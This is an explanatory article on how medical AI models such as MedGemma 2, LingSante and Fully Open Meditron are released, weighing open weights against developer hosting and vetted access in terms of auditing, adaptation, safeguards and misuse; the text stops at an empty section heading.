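# Open-Weight and Proprietary Medical AI Models: Research Access, Auditing, Misuse and the Governance of Releases

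## Medical AI models and the ways they are released

A medical AI model is a computer program trained on medical text, images, patient records or biological data and used for tasks in health care or health research, such as reading a chest X-ray, answering a doctor's question about a drug or predicting which patients will fall ill. Developers release these models in very different ways. Google lets anyone who accepts its terms download MedGemma 2, a model for medical text and images, and run it on a hospital server or a phone. OpenAI keeps GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, on servers it controls and gives access only to organisations it has approved. What a hospital, a researcher or a regulator can do with a model depends heavily on how its developer released it, and people in the field disagree about which approach is right.

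### What counts as a medical model

The best-known type of medical AI model is the language model, which takes in text and generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Clinicians use language models to look up evidence, summarise a patient's notes or draft a letter.

An image model takes in a scan, a photograph or a microscope slide and may produce a label, an outline around a tumour, or a list of numbers that helps a hospital find similar images. Google published a small image model, MedSigLIP, alongside the first MedGemma in 2025. It has 400 million parameters, according to The Decoder's *Google unveils MedGemma, an open source AI model suite for medical applications*. In *MedGemma*, Google Research recommends MedSigLIP for tasks with a structured answer, such as classification, and MedGemma for free text, such as a radiology report.

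Patient-record models are trained on long sequences of dated events (diagnoses, prescriptions, test results) and estimate a person's likely next events. Biology models are trained on data about DNA, proteins or small molecules. Researchers use them to design drugs and plan experiments, usually without involving patients. Much of the worry about deliberate misuse concerns these biology models.

In practice the categories overlap. Google trained MedGemma 2 on de-identified or licensed data: health records, medical literature, X-rays, CT and MRI scans, ultrasound, pathology slides, eye photographs, heart traces and surgical video, according to *Google推出新一代醫療AI開放模型MedGemma 2 可查病歷、分析醫療影像 手機也能離線執行* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報.

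All of these models consist mostly of weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output. (Model sizes are usually given in "parameters", which here means the same thing.) Training starts with random weights. The developer feeds in examples, measures how wrong the output is, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The trained weights are saved in one or more files. Anyone who has the files can run and change the model, which is why much of the argument about release concerns who gets them.

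A developer that keeps a model's weights to itself can still let others use the model through an app or a programming interface (API). With an API, the customer's software sends a request over the internet to a server that runs the model, and the server sends back the answer. Vercel's *Ling 3.0 Flash Sante*, for example, is a page where the cloud company offers API access to a health model made by the Chinese firm Ant Group. The customer names the model and enters the question in a few lines of code, and pays about 7 cents per million tokens sent and 22 cents per million received. The customer can also cap the length of the answer, set how much reasoning the model does first, and attach outside tools, but none of these options gives access to the weights.

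### How a general model becomes a medical one

Most medical language models are built from general ones. Google built MedGemma 2 on Gemma 4, its general open-weight model. Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* describes how the company built the first MedGemma from Gemma 3 and added an image encoder (the part that converts a picture into numbers the language model can use) trained on de-identified medical images, including chest X-rays, skin photographs and eye images. Ant Group's largest health model, LingSante-3.1-flash, is based on a general model of the same size, which Ant's AI research lab, inclusionAI, describes in *Ling-3.1-flash*.

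Ant combined four kinds of training to get from one to the other, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Ant Group Open-Sources LingSante, a 560B Medical AI Model*:

- pretraining on a mixture that includes medical text, which mainly adds knowledge;
- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples of good answers;
- reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to the better-scoring ones;
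- distillation, in which the model learns from the outputs of several other models.

The gain from medical training seems to depend on how well the model performed beforehand. In Google's own tests of clinical-formula calculations, medical training raised the larger MedGemma 2 model's score from 66.2% to 72.8% and the smaller one's from 37.9% to 59.1%, according to 自由時報.

A hospital or a software company can then adapt the model again for its own purpose. Google's *MedGemma*, a developer guide for the earlier versions, lists three ways to do this. The least demanding is prompting, which means writing careful instructions, perhaps with a few examples of the desired answer, without changing the weights. Another is to connect the model to other software, such as a web search or a tool that reads health records. Both work about as well with a hosted model as with a downloaded one.

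Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a user needs either the files or a developer willing to do the fine-tuning on its own servers. Google's guide points to LoRA, a technique that reduces the computing resources needed. Suppose one layer of a model holds a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA freezes that grid and adds to it the product of two thin grids, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096. Training changes only the thin grids, which together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original. Jacaranda Health, a maternal-care organisation, fine-tuned an earlier MedGemma so that a text-message service for mothers in Tanzania could work in local languages. Google asks developers to validate any adapted model for its intended task, including models adapted by prompting alone.

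### The steps of access

The forms of release run from complete secrecy to complete openness. The table sets them in order of how much leaves the developer's hands.

| Step | What a user can see | What a user can change | What the developer can prevent | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Whatever the developer chooses to publish about the model | Nothing | All outside use | There is nothing to undo |
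| Hosted use | The model's answers | Prompts, settings and attached tools; sometimes fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Particular requests, answers and customers | Yes, at any time |
| Vetted access | Answers, or the weights if the developer hands them over | As for hosted use, or as for a download | Use by anyone it has not approved | Yes if hosted; by contract only, once an approved user has the weights |
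| Restricted download | The weights | Anything in the model | Uses that its terms forbid, and only by legal action | No |
| Free download | The weights | Anything in the model | Very little | No |
| Full openness | Weights, training data, data-preparation steps and training code | Anything, including the training itself | Very little | No |

The biggest difference between ways of releasing a model is whether others can download its files. A developer that hosts a model can block a dangerous request, quickly correct a fault for every user, or switch the model off. Once people have downloaded the model, the developer can do none of this to their copies. It can delete the download page, and it can publish a better version and hope that people switch to it.

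A developer's power to alter or retire a hosted model can be a problem for customers, such as a hospital that tested the model some months earlier. Google Research argues that its own downloadable models avoid this because each is a snapshot, or fixed version, whereas a model behind an API can change without the user asking. Some hosted services also offer snapshots, but the developer decides how long they remain available.

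Vetted access is hard to place in any such ranking. Approved users may get more than the public gets from an ordinary hosted model, such as a version with fewer refusals or even the weights themselves, but far fewer people get access. A step down the table therefore means that the developer gives up more control, but not necessarily that more people benefit.

The difference between restricted and free download is smaller than the names suggest. To download one of the earlier MedGemma models from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, a user logs in and agrees to Google's terms. The site processes these requests immediately, according to Google's *MedGemma model card*. Nobody checks who the applicants are or how they plan to use the model. Accepting the terms creates a legal obligation, which may matter more to a hospital with lawyers than to an anonymous user.

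Companies and journalists often use "open source" both for models whose weights are free to download and for fully open models, which also come with their training data and code. The difference is substantial. A researcher with only the weights can run any test on the model and still not know whether the training data included the test questions, or which hospitals' patients it represents. Someone who also has the data and code can check both and, given enough computing power, retrain the model without a suspect portion of the data.

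### Where the main models stood in December 2026

OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of its chatbot for health professionals, is a hosted product. OpenEvidence, an app from the company of the same name, is also hosted and answers doctors' questions with references to the medical literature. Doctors who use either product see its answers but don't get the model itself. GPT-Rosalind is the leading example of vetted access.

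MedGemma 2 is a restricted download. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026), Google's announcement of 3 December, presents it as a model for building clinical tools that run on servers or offline devices. It comes in two sizes. *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the larger, 26B, has 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, divides much of the model into blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. It saves computation but not memory, because any block may be needed for the next token. At 16-bit precision each weight takes two bytes, so the weights fill about 50 gigabytes. 自由時報 reports that the model needs 58 gigabytes in use, and Google recommends a graphics processor with at least 80. Many hospitals could afford one such data-centre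 or workstation card, though it is expensive.

The smaller size, E4B, has about 4 billion "effective" parameters and needs about 18 gigabytes in its original form. Google also offers a compressed build for phones, tablets and clinics without an internet connection, which stores the weights at 4 and 8 bits and needs only 4 to 5 gigabytes. Google reports that this build produces between 17 and 22 tokens a second on recent high-end phones, which is faster than most people read. Faisal points out that Google has published no accuracy scores for it. Such compression can reduce accuracy, so a clinic that wants the offline build cannot rely on the original version's scores and has to run its own tests.

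Both sizes can also write the queries that fetch a patient's history from a record system, and generate code for a clinical calculation for the hospital's own software to run. The small one can transcribe a doctor's recorded dictation, but not live speech. Google describes MedGemma 2 as a foundation for developers to adapt and check for each use, and warns against basing diagnosis or treatment directly on its output. The company reports more than 10 million downloads of the MedGemma family since 2025 and over 1,000 derivative models, and it would be impossible to recall them all.

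Ant Group's LingSante-3.1 is free to download. Ant announced the release on 23 November 2026, when its consumer health app, Afu, was already using the flagship model, according to *蚂蚁百灵开源医疗健康模型 LingSante-3.1-flash* (2026) by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. Ant says Afu has 150 million users. The flagship has 560 billion parameters, 25 billion of them active per token, and can take in up to a million tokens at once, according to inclusionAI's *LingSante-3.1-flash*. Its MIT licence lets anyone use, modify and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice and licence text with it. Ant nonetheless describes the model as intended for research and evaluation only.

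A model that is free to download can still be hard to run. Even at one byte per weight, 560 billion parameters need 560 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill seven 80-gigabyte processors. Ant seems to have intended its second release, LingSante-3.1-air-VL, which handles images as well as text, for smaller institutions. inclusionAI's *LingSante-3.1-air-VL* lists 124 billion parameters, 5.5 billion of them active, under the same licence. That is still about five times the size of the larger MedGemma 2 model. Ant plans to release the rest of the family, including models for predicting disease risk, in later phases.

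Fully Open Meditron, from the Swiss university EPFL, is at the most open end of the range. Its developers published the training data, the steps used to prepare it and the code along with the weights.

A model can be released in more than one way at once. Google Cloud customers can run MedGemma 2 on Google's servers, and Ant sells access to LingSante-3.1-flash through an API for those who lack the hardware. A developer can also change how it releases a model. Ant probably offered its previous health model, Ling-3.0-flash-Sante, only as a hosted service for about a month before releasing the weights openly. The model appeared on Vercel's service on 4 September 2026. Three days later LLM Reference's *Ling 3.0 Flash Santé* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of AI models, listed it as proprietary, available through an API, with its weights unreleased. By late October inclusionAI's *Ling-3.0-flash-Sante*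 offered the weights to everyone under the MIT licence, and Toolome's *LingSante-3.1-flash*, an entry in a directory of AI tools for biology, dates the open release to that month. Some users may have been able to get the files sooner, because LLM Reference had already noticed a listing on ModelScope, a Chinese site similar to Hugging Face.

A developer can release the weights of a hosted model later, but it cannot recall a snapshot whose weights are already public. Ant, for example, could keep the weights of its next model private but cannot withdraw the ones it has released. This gives developers some reason to start with hosting when they are unsure about a model's risks. It also gives a hospital some reason to want the files if it is unsure about a supplier.

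### Three positions

Supporters of open weights want hospitals and researchers to be able to hold, inspect and adapt the models they rely on. Those who favour hosting think patients are safer when the company that built a model keeps control of it, because that company can correct its faults, watch for abuse and answer for the results. Advocates of vetting would give only approved users access to the most capable or most hazardous models. These positions can be combined. Google releases MedGemma's weights for free and sells hosted access to Gemini, and many people would release the weights of a model that reads X-rays but restrict access to one that designs viruses.

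The camps disagree partly about facts: whether open models now do clinical work as well as closed ones, how much an outside auditor can learn from a model's answers alone, and how much a freely available model adds to what a malicious person could already do. They also weigh practical burdens differently. A hospital with its own copy of a model does not depend on a supplier, but it bears the cost of running the model. Keeping patient data on site prevents some kinds of leak but leaves the data exposed to others. And if a downloaded model that one company fine-tuned and another installed contributes to a patient's death, it is much harder to say who should be held responsible than when a single developer ran the whole service.

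## The case for open weights

Riedemann, Labonne and Gilbert (2024), in *The path forward for large language models in medicine is open*, argue that the future of language models in medicine "must be based on transparent and controllable open-source models". Openness, they say, lets companies that build medical tools control the safety and quality of the model underneath, and lets health professionals hold that model to account. Other supporters add the needs of particular hospitals and patients. Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

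1. Doctors and regulators need to be able to inspect a tool that influences care.
2. Once a hospital has tested the tool, it should stay the same until the hospital decides to change it.
3. The hospital needs to be able to adapt the tool to its own patients, who may differ from the people in the training data.
4. The tool has to run where the records are, because some records cannot leave the institution.
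5. A developer that hosts a model can offer some of this, but can also withdraw it. Only someone who holds the weights has all four.
6. So medicine should build on models whose weights are available.

Most of the disagreement is over whether a hospital needs the weights to get these benefits. The case that it does is fairly strong for adaptation. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* (Nahm, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points to well-documented gaps in AI models' performance on darker skin. A clinic that holds the weights can test a model on photographs of its own patients and fine-tune it where it does badly. *Health AI Developer Foundations* (Kiraly, Baur and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Google, which develops such models, similarly calls fine-tuning on local data "likely essential" for higher performance. Some developers will fine-tune a hosted model for a customer,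 but they decide which models and methods to offer.

The other needs support the case for open weights less clearly. One is keeping a tool fixed, and Nahm and colleagues say that vendors routinely retire hosted versions within months. But a vendor could promise to keep a version for longer, and some hospitals would accept that. Weights also permit tests that nobody can run through an API, but many useful tests need only the model's answers.

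Nahm and colleagues concede that an American clinic can lawfully use a hosted model, instead of running one where its records are kept, if the vendor signs the contract that US health-privacy law requires. They object that the clinic then depends on the vendor's data policies and prices. They also accept that hosted models remain better for some tasks and that local copies will vary between practices. They conclude that local models may be the better choice for "many dermatologic workflows", a much narrower claim than the one Riedemann and colleagues make about medicine as a whole.

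### Control and equity

Some supporters care most about who controls medical AI. Toma and colleagues warned in *Nature* in 2023 against ceding control of generative AI in health care to large technology companies. The Decoder's *Big Tech's race to control generative AI in healthcare raises ethical concerns* summarises their view that medical professionals, not commercial interests, should drive development to protect people's privacy and safety.

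Open weights only partly address this worry. A hospital that downloads MedGemma or LingSante can decide how to use the model but had no say in what Google or Ant Group put into it.

Others make the case on grounds of fairness. Hosted models usually require an account and a payment, and some companies block whole countries, according to *Open-Source Large Language Models and AI Health Equity* (2026), a viewpoint by researchers mostly at Sun Yat-sen University in China. Weights under a permissive licence reach any institution with enough computing power. Within a few months of the Chinese company DeepSeek releasing its models, hundreds of Chinese hospitals announced that they had installed them locally. (The viewpoint calls these models "fully open-source", but DeepSeek has not published their training data, so they are open-weight models.)

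The viewpoint rates hosted models as consistent but generic in quality, and open ones as variable but adaptable. It predicts that general medical advice will be about equally good from either kind, and suggests that a local model could do better on specialised care if the hospital has enough expertise to tune it. In its assessment, the services on offer to an individual patient with a phone do not differ fundamentally, so any gain in equity has to come through hospitals and software companies.

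This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The paper reviews model web pages, DeepSeek's technical documents and 80 academic publications. It does not compare patients' health between places that use open models and places that use closed ones, and a hospital's announcement that it has installed a model is weak evidence that doctors use it. The paper also acknowledges that poorer hospitals may only be able to run the smaller versions, which could widen the gap that open models are supposed to close.

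### Google's move from approved access to downloads

Google is a useful test case because it offered some of its medical models first as a hosted service and later as downloads. The earliest, CXR Foundation, dates from July 2022 and analyses chest X-rays. A research team sent its images to Google's servers and received an embedding for each one, a list of numbers that summarises the image. The team then trained a small classifier on the embeddings.

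*Simplified Transfer Learning for Chest Radiography Model Development* (Uddin and Sellergren, 2022) reports that a tuberculosis classifier built from the embeddings of just 45 images did no worse than radiologists on X-rays from an outside dataset. The team needed few images of its own because Google had already trained the underlying network on more than 800,000 X-rays from partners in the United States and India.

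Groups had to apply for access and Google had to approve them, as Healthcare Brew reported in 2024. Kiraly and colleagues write that users could send only de-identified data and could use the results only for research.

In April 2023 Google took a middle course between open and proprietary release by putting the weights of several X-ray and pathology models on PhysioNet, a repository for medical research data (Azizi, Freyberg and colleagues, 2023, *Medical AI Research Foundations*). Only credentialed users who had completed a research training course and signed an agreement could download them, and Google included only models whose medical training data was public. Google still kept its next two tools, announced in March 2024, on its own servers, again for research use only (Steiner and Pilgrim, 2024, *Health-specific embedding tools for dermatology and pathology*).

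On 25 November 2024, Google released the weights of its X-ray, skin and pathology models for anyone to download, fine-tune and use in commercial products. In *Helping everyone build AI for healthcare applications with open foundation models*, Thelin and Kirmizibayrak (2024) explain that many users of the hosted versions had asked for downloadable ones because their data could not leave their institutions. Some also wanted to build tools for clinical care.

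Shravya Shetty, an engineering director at Google, told Healthcare Brew that research-only access had created "bottlenecks" that kept people from getting the most out of the models. Shetty said that with the weights, developers could tune a model on their own data, validate it themselves and deploy it however they chose.

If an X-ray cannot leave the hospital, the model has to run there, and no change to Google's terms would have helped. But Google could have dropped its ban on clinical and commercial use and kept hosting the models, as many companies do. Google's experience therefore supports open weights where data cannot move, but it is much weaker evidence that clinical products in general need them.

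Google's researchers also saw advantages in hosting. A hosted service can convert images into the right format and handle sudden demand, which users must do themselves if they download a model. Kiraly and colleagues also note that the terms of some datasets forbid releasing any model trained on them, so hosting may be the only way to let other researchers benefit from those models. When Google released the X-ray, skin and pathology weights, it kept its CT and audio models as hosted research tools. It opened the audio model, which analyses sounds such as coughs, in March 2025, according to its list of health AI releases.

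MedGemma followed in May 2025. More than 850 teams entered a competition to build on Google's open medical models, and the winners, announced in March 2026, included tools for tuberculosis screening and for detecting disease outbreaks in West Africa. That suggests many people had ideas Google would not have pursued itself, though competition entries are far from proven clinical tools. Google also has a commercial reason to release the models for free, since developers who start with one may well pay to run it on Google's cloud.

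### Do weights alone make a model open?

Supporters of openness disagree about how much a developer has to publish. The EPFL team, which released its models in May 2026, takes the strictest view. Its paper, *Fully Open Meditron* (Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues, 2026), argues that weights alone don't allow a proper audit, because they don't show whether a model learned from clinical guidelines or from text another model made up. The paper classes MedGemma as opaque because Google has not published the model's training data or the process that produced its synthetic data.

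Their openness table separates what the developer of the general base model has released from what the developer of the medical version has released. These are some of its rows, slightly condensed:

| Model | Base model's data and code | Base model's weights | Medical training data | Synthetic-data process | Medical training code | Final weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Med-Gemini (Google) | No | No | No | No | No | No |
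| MedGemma 27B (Google) | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Aloe Beta (built on Meta's Llama 3.1) | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Gemma-3-27B-MeditronFO (EPFL) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apertus-70B-MeditronFO (EPFL) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two EPFL models had the same medical training, but one is built on Apertus, a Swiss general model with public training data, and the other on Google's Gemma 3, whose training data is not public. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues therefore class the Gemma version as only "partially open".

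### How EPFL built Fully Open Meditron

The team began with eight public collections of medical questions and answers, containing about 217,000 items. The collections include American and Indian exam questions, questions about research abstracts, health queries from search engines and a set of questions from across Africa. The team put everything into one conversational format with step-by-step reasoning. They then used a language model to label the items by setting, severity and specialty, and found some large gaps. Only 15% of the items concerned emergency care, and fewer than 9% concerned a life-threatening condition.

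To fill the gaps they turned to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which generated three kinds of synthetic data:

- about 215,000 new questions modelled on the public ones;
- about 146,000 questions based on clinical guidelines, from a collection of 46,469 guidelines issued by 16 institutions;
- about 24,000 open-ended cases modelled on ones that clinicians had written for MOOVE, a platform where experts compare models' answers.

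With the guideline prompt, the developers supplied one document at a time and requested ten questions that could be answered from that document alone. At that rate, 146,000 questions would cover only about a third of the collection. Among the MOOVE-style cases, the share set in emergency care rose to 38.7%, and the share that were life-threatening rose to 31.8%. When a question had a known correct answer, the developers had the model try up to eight times until its answer matched.

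Before generating data at scale, the developers asked four physicians to review the prompts and some sample output. The panel had worked in Europe, the United States and several African settings, and it improved the instructions, for instance by ensuring that a rule against "outdated" medicine did not exclude treatments that are still standard where resources are scarce. The physicians checked only three question-and-answer pairs for each prompt template, which could catch a systematic fault in a prompt but left nearly all of the 385,000 synthetic items unread by a doctor.

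The developers next removed test questions from the training data, so that the model could not score well by having seen them. They flagged every training item that shared a run of eight tokens with a test question, aligned the two texts, and deleted the item if the texts were similar enough. This catches copies and light rewording but can miss a thorough paraphrase. Their list of tests for this check also omits HealthBench (an OpenAI test that scores free-text answers against rubrics written by physicians) and the MOOVE cases, both of which they used to evaluate the finished models.

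Fine-tuning the largest model on the resulting data took less than seven hours on 32 graphics processors, so another university could retrain it without a suspect part of the data. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues retrained the Apertus model without any of the guideline questions, its average benchmark score rose slightly, from 53.8% to 54.3%, and its open-ended answers were about as good as before. This is surprising, because guidelines might have seemed among the most valuable data.

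### What the results show

The training raised the Apertus model's average score on five medical benchmarks from 47.2% to 53.8%. All five fully open models that the team trained improved, and the smallest ones improved most. But Apertus's score on a standard test of following general instructions fell from 64.7% to 41.0%. Mixing in some general training data reversed most of that loss but also removed most of the improvement in open-ended medical answers.

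Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues compared the EPFL version of Gemma 3 with MedGemma, which Google built on the same base. They had another language model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, judge which of the two gave the better answer to each of 12,602 clinical prompts. The EPFL version won 58.6% of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. It also scored higher on HealthBench, by 58.0% to 55.9%.

The value of this result depends on how reliable the judge is. The team compared its choices with those of 204 human raters, on a scale of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge scored 0.23 and the median human 0.29, so it was somewhat worse than a typical rater on a task where raters often disagreed. It was much worse at detecting harm. On a five-point scale for harmlessness, humans rated the answers they preferred 0.76 points above the ones they rejected, while the judge's gap was 0.03. The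 developers warn against using it to decide whether a model is safe to deploy.

One of their published examples, in which a radiologist at a Lausanne hospital asks how to scan an injured cyclist, points to another weakness. The judge preferred the EPFL model's answer partly because it referred to the hospital's advanced scanning equipment, which the prompt had not mentioned. The judge had no way to know whether those details were true.

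EPFL's training also contributed little to the HealthBench lead. The original Gemma 3 had already scored 57.5%, so the open data added about half a point, while Google's medical training had lowered the score. Public and synthetic data can therefore compete with Google's private mixture on open-ended questions, at least when an AI judge grades the answers. But the model that beat MedGemma is the partially open one, so the result doesn't show that a fully open model has caught up. The comparison also predates MedGemma 2.

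### What full openness costs

Averaged across the five benchmarks, MedGemma scored 60.7%, the EPFL version of Gemma 58.6% and the fully open Apertus version 53.8%. With the same base model, doing without Google's private data lowered the score by about two points. Switching to a base model with public training data lowered it by almost five more. The two base models differ in other ways, so this split is rough, but it suggests that much of the drop in score from full openness comes from the base model.

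The gap was larger on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, than in the average scores. MedGemma scored 86.1% on MedQA and the EPFL version of Gemma scored 77.6%.

Even the fully open model is partly opaque, because about 64% of its medical training examples came from GPT-OSS-120B, whose training data OpenAI has not published. An auditor can read every synthetic question but cannot trace the source of the medical knowledge behind it. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues suggest using a teacher model with fully public origins as a possible next step. They released their dataset under a research-use licence, which limits how companies can use it.

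The hardest limit is patient data. A developer may have permission to train on hospital records and release the resulting weights, but not to publish the records. Fully Open Meditron avoids the problem by using exam questions, guidelines and written cases, with no hospital records or scans. Developers of image models have a harder time avoiding patient data. CheXpert, one of the public collections that Google used for its 2023 release, has about 224,000 chest X-rays from 65,000 patients. Google used more than a million X-rays, from nine hospitals in India and the United States, for one of the X-ray models it opened in 2024.

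## The case for models hosted by their developer

Google lets anyone download MedGemma, but it has kept the weights of two other medical systems, Med-PaLM and AMIE. OpenAI keeps the weights of the models behind all its health products. Neither company has written a manifesto for hosting, but the reasons scattered through their announcements, papers and help pages add up to an argument:

1. Medical models make mistakes that testing before release does not catch, and some of those mistakes can harm patients.
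2. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for mistakes in real use and filter out dangerous questions and answers.
3. When it finds a fault, it can correct the model for every user at once, or withdraw it.
4. It can begin with a few trusted organisations, or with licensed clinicians, and widen access as evidence comes in.
5. A hospital gets a contract with a named company and needs neither its own servers nor a machine-learning team.
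6. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer can no longer filter, correct, withdraw or restrict the copies.
7. So a developer should host a medical model, at least until people understand its risks well.

A developer can provide the convenience described in the fifth premise without keeping the weights private, as Google does by offering MedGemma 2 both as a download and on its own servers. The case for keeping weights private therefore depends mostly on safety.

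### Med-PaLM and AMIE

In April 2023 Google announced that it would soon offer Med-PaLM 2, the first language model to score above 85% on the MedQA exam questions, only to selected Google Cloud customers for limited testing. *A responsible path to generative AI in healthcare* (Gupta and Waldron, 2023) said that Google still had to learn how exam performance could benefit patients and health workers, and that a few trusted organisations could help it find out.

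Google had already assessed whether the first Med-PaLM's answers could cause harm. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023), clinicians rated the likelihood and severity of harm if someone acted on an answer. But only one clinician rated each answer, and ratings of written answers can't show how doctors will use a model at work.

Early testers of Med-PaLM 2 included the hospital chain HCA Healthcare, the Mayo Clinic and the records company Meditech, according to Healthcare Dive. In August 2023 Gupta and Corrado, in *How 3 healthcare organizations are using generative AI*, credited these testers with helping to improve the technology and promised to give more customers access. Google would not tell Healthcare Dive how many. The model later became part of MedLM, a family of models for Google Cloud customers, according to Google Research's *Med-PaLM*.

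In May 2025, two years after customers began testing Med-PaLM 2, Google released the weights of MedGemma, which scored 86.1% on MedQA in EPFL's tests. Google had tightly restricted a model with a similar score in 2023, but it no longer treated such a score as a reason to withhold a model. Perhaps Google had learned enough from its testers to relax its restrictions. It may also have seen less point in withholding models once other companies were releasing capable ones.

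Google has more reason to be cautious with AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, because it talks to patients and proposes diagnoses and treatments. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026) describes a version in which one agent talks to the patient and another plans the care. The planning agent searches a library of 627 clinical guidelines, reads about six of them for a typical case, drafts four plans and merges them into one with citations.

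The researchers tested this version on 100 invented cases, each spread over three text-chat visits with a trained actor playing the patient. The same actors also consulted 21 primary care doctors. Specialists compared the results without knowing which came from AMIE. They judged AMIE's overall management reasoning as good as the doctors' and its plans more precise and closer to the guidelines, as Schaekermann (2026) reports in *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health conditions*.

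These results came from consultations with actors, so they don't answer the most important question, which is whether bad advice from the system would harm real patients. Schaekermann and Chen (2026), in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, argue that conversational AI should meet standards of evidence like those for other medical interventions. They describe a sequence of simulations, a small study at one medical centre where a supervisor could interrupt the conversation, and a randomised trial across the United States with the care provider Included Health. Google Research has reported that no conversations had to be stopped for safety during supervised use in a clinic. The national study was under way by June 2026, and Google still describes AMIE as a research system that needs more study before clinical deployment.

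If Google released AMIE's weights now, clinics could start using it without a supervisor before the trial had shown whether it was safe. This is probably the best argument for hosting in any of the companies' documents, but it applies only until the trial ends. A good result would remove much of the reason for keeping the weights private.

### How OpenAI offers its health products

OpenAI has moved into everyday use much faster. By July 2026, more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The feature announced in that post lets American users connect their medical records and Apple Health data to the chatbot. OpenAI does not intend it for diagnosis or treatment.

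OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians on 22 April 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Treats Healthcare With New ChatGPT for Clinicians*. It searches medical sources, cites them, and drafts notes and referral letters. It is free to verified physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists in the United States. OpenEvidence is also free to verified US clinicians.

Hospitals can buy ChatGPT for Healthcare, which OpenAI introduced in January 2026 with customers including HCA Healthcare, Cedars-Sinai and Boston Children's Hospital. A hospital can control which staff see what, keep audit logs and hold its own encryption keys. It can also sign a business associate agreement (BAA) with OpenAI, the contract that US health-privacy law requires of such vendors. Boston Children's had earlier commissioned a custom tool built on OpenAI's models. Its chief innovation officer, John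 Brownstein, welcomed the new product as a way to reach more of the hospital's clinical, research and administrative staff.

OpenAI also cites a study with the care provider Penda Health, in which an assistant built on OpenAI's models reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment. The study is encouraging evidence for the assistant, but it doesn't show that the same model would have done worse on a clinic's own server.

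Contracts with a named company offer limited protection. OpenAI makes promises about data, but its help page *ChatGPT for Clinicians* leaves clinicians responsible for every care decision and tells them to verify what they read. Individual clinicians can sign a business associate agreement (BAA), but according to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, consumers cannot, so they rely on the company's privacy notice and terms of service. The Startup Fortune article in EPIC's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026) notes that OpenAI can update those terms at any time.

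### How a hosted safeguard works

A nurse practitioner who wants to ask ChatGPT for Clinicians about a child's drug dose first signs in and enters a National Provider Identifier, the number that identifies a US health professional. An outside company then verifies the nurse's licence, and the nurse accepts the services agreement. National Provider Identifiers are public, so the check depends on how well the company confirms that the applicant is the person on the licence.

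A hosted service can run one filter on a nurse's question before it reaches the model and another on the answer before it reaches the nurse. A filter is often a smaller model trained to recognise particular kinds of text. It can block a request, pass it to a more cautious model or add a warning to seek urgent care. A filter that is too strict will also block legitimate questions, which may include a clinician's question about a dangerous dose.

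*Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025) describes a version of Google's AMIE with an unusually strict filter. The system interviews the patient but may not give individual medical advice. It writes a summary for a physician, who reviews the case. Before ChatGPT, OpenAI's consumer product, sends health information to another connected app, such as a training plan for a running partner, additional safeguards check that this matches what the user asked for. ChatGPT may also ask the user to confirm.

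A hosted service keeps a record of its use, so a hospital's audit log can show who used the system and when. These records matter more as models begin to take actions as well as answer questions. In November 2026 OpenAI described agents that use hospital software by clicking and typing, for example to request an insurer's approval for an MRI scan. OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) describes settings that organisations can use to approve actions and limit what an agent can reach. OpenAI also runs automated monitors on live health conversations to flag possible factual errors.

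When an answer is flagged, somebody has to decide whether it was wrong, what caused the error and who else received it. A single clinic might see one odd dose and treat it as a fluke, but a developer with records from thousands of clinics could find the same error elsewhere. OpenAI also uses physicians to review its models more broadly. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they have assessed more than 700,000 example responses, and that their criticisms become scoring rules for later models. This review improves quality in general, but it doesn't investigate what happened to a particular patient.

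Finally, the developer fixes the fault. It might change a filter, replace an outdated guideline in the library the model searches, or train a new model. In May 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant to all its free users, who didn't have to install anything. Physicians found that it missed warning signs and referrals less often than older models.

Downloading affects each of these safeguards differently:

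| Safeguard | What happens once anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|
| Account check | The developer can check who downloads a copy from its own page, but not who gets a copy after that |
| Filters | Separate filters stay behind unless the new holder installs some; refusals trained into the weights remain, but fine-tuning can remove them |
| Logging | The developer sees nothing; a hospital can keep its own logs |
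| Incident review | A hospital can review its own cases, but the developer no longer sees patterns across hospitals |
| Update | The developer can publish a better version, but each holder decides whether to install it |
| Withdrawal | The developer can take down the download page, but existing copies keep working |

A well-run hospital can rebuild much of this protection for its own staff by checking identities, filtering answers, keeping logs and sharing its findings with other hospitals. Developer hosting protects people most where nobody else would do that work: in a small clinic without the expertise, at a software company that cuts corners, or with someone who wants a dangerous answer. The safety argument for developer hosting is much stronger for a product open to the public than for one that only large hospitals will run.

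### Who sees what the developer sees

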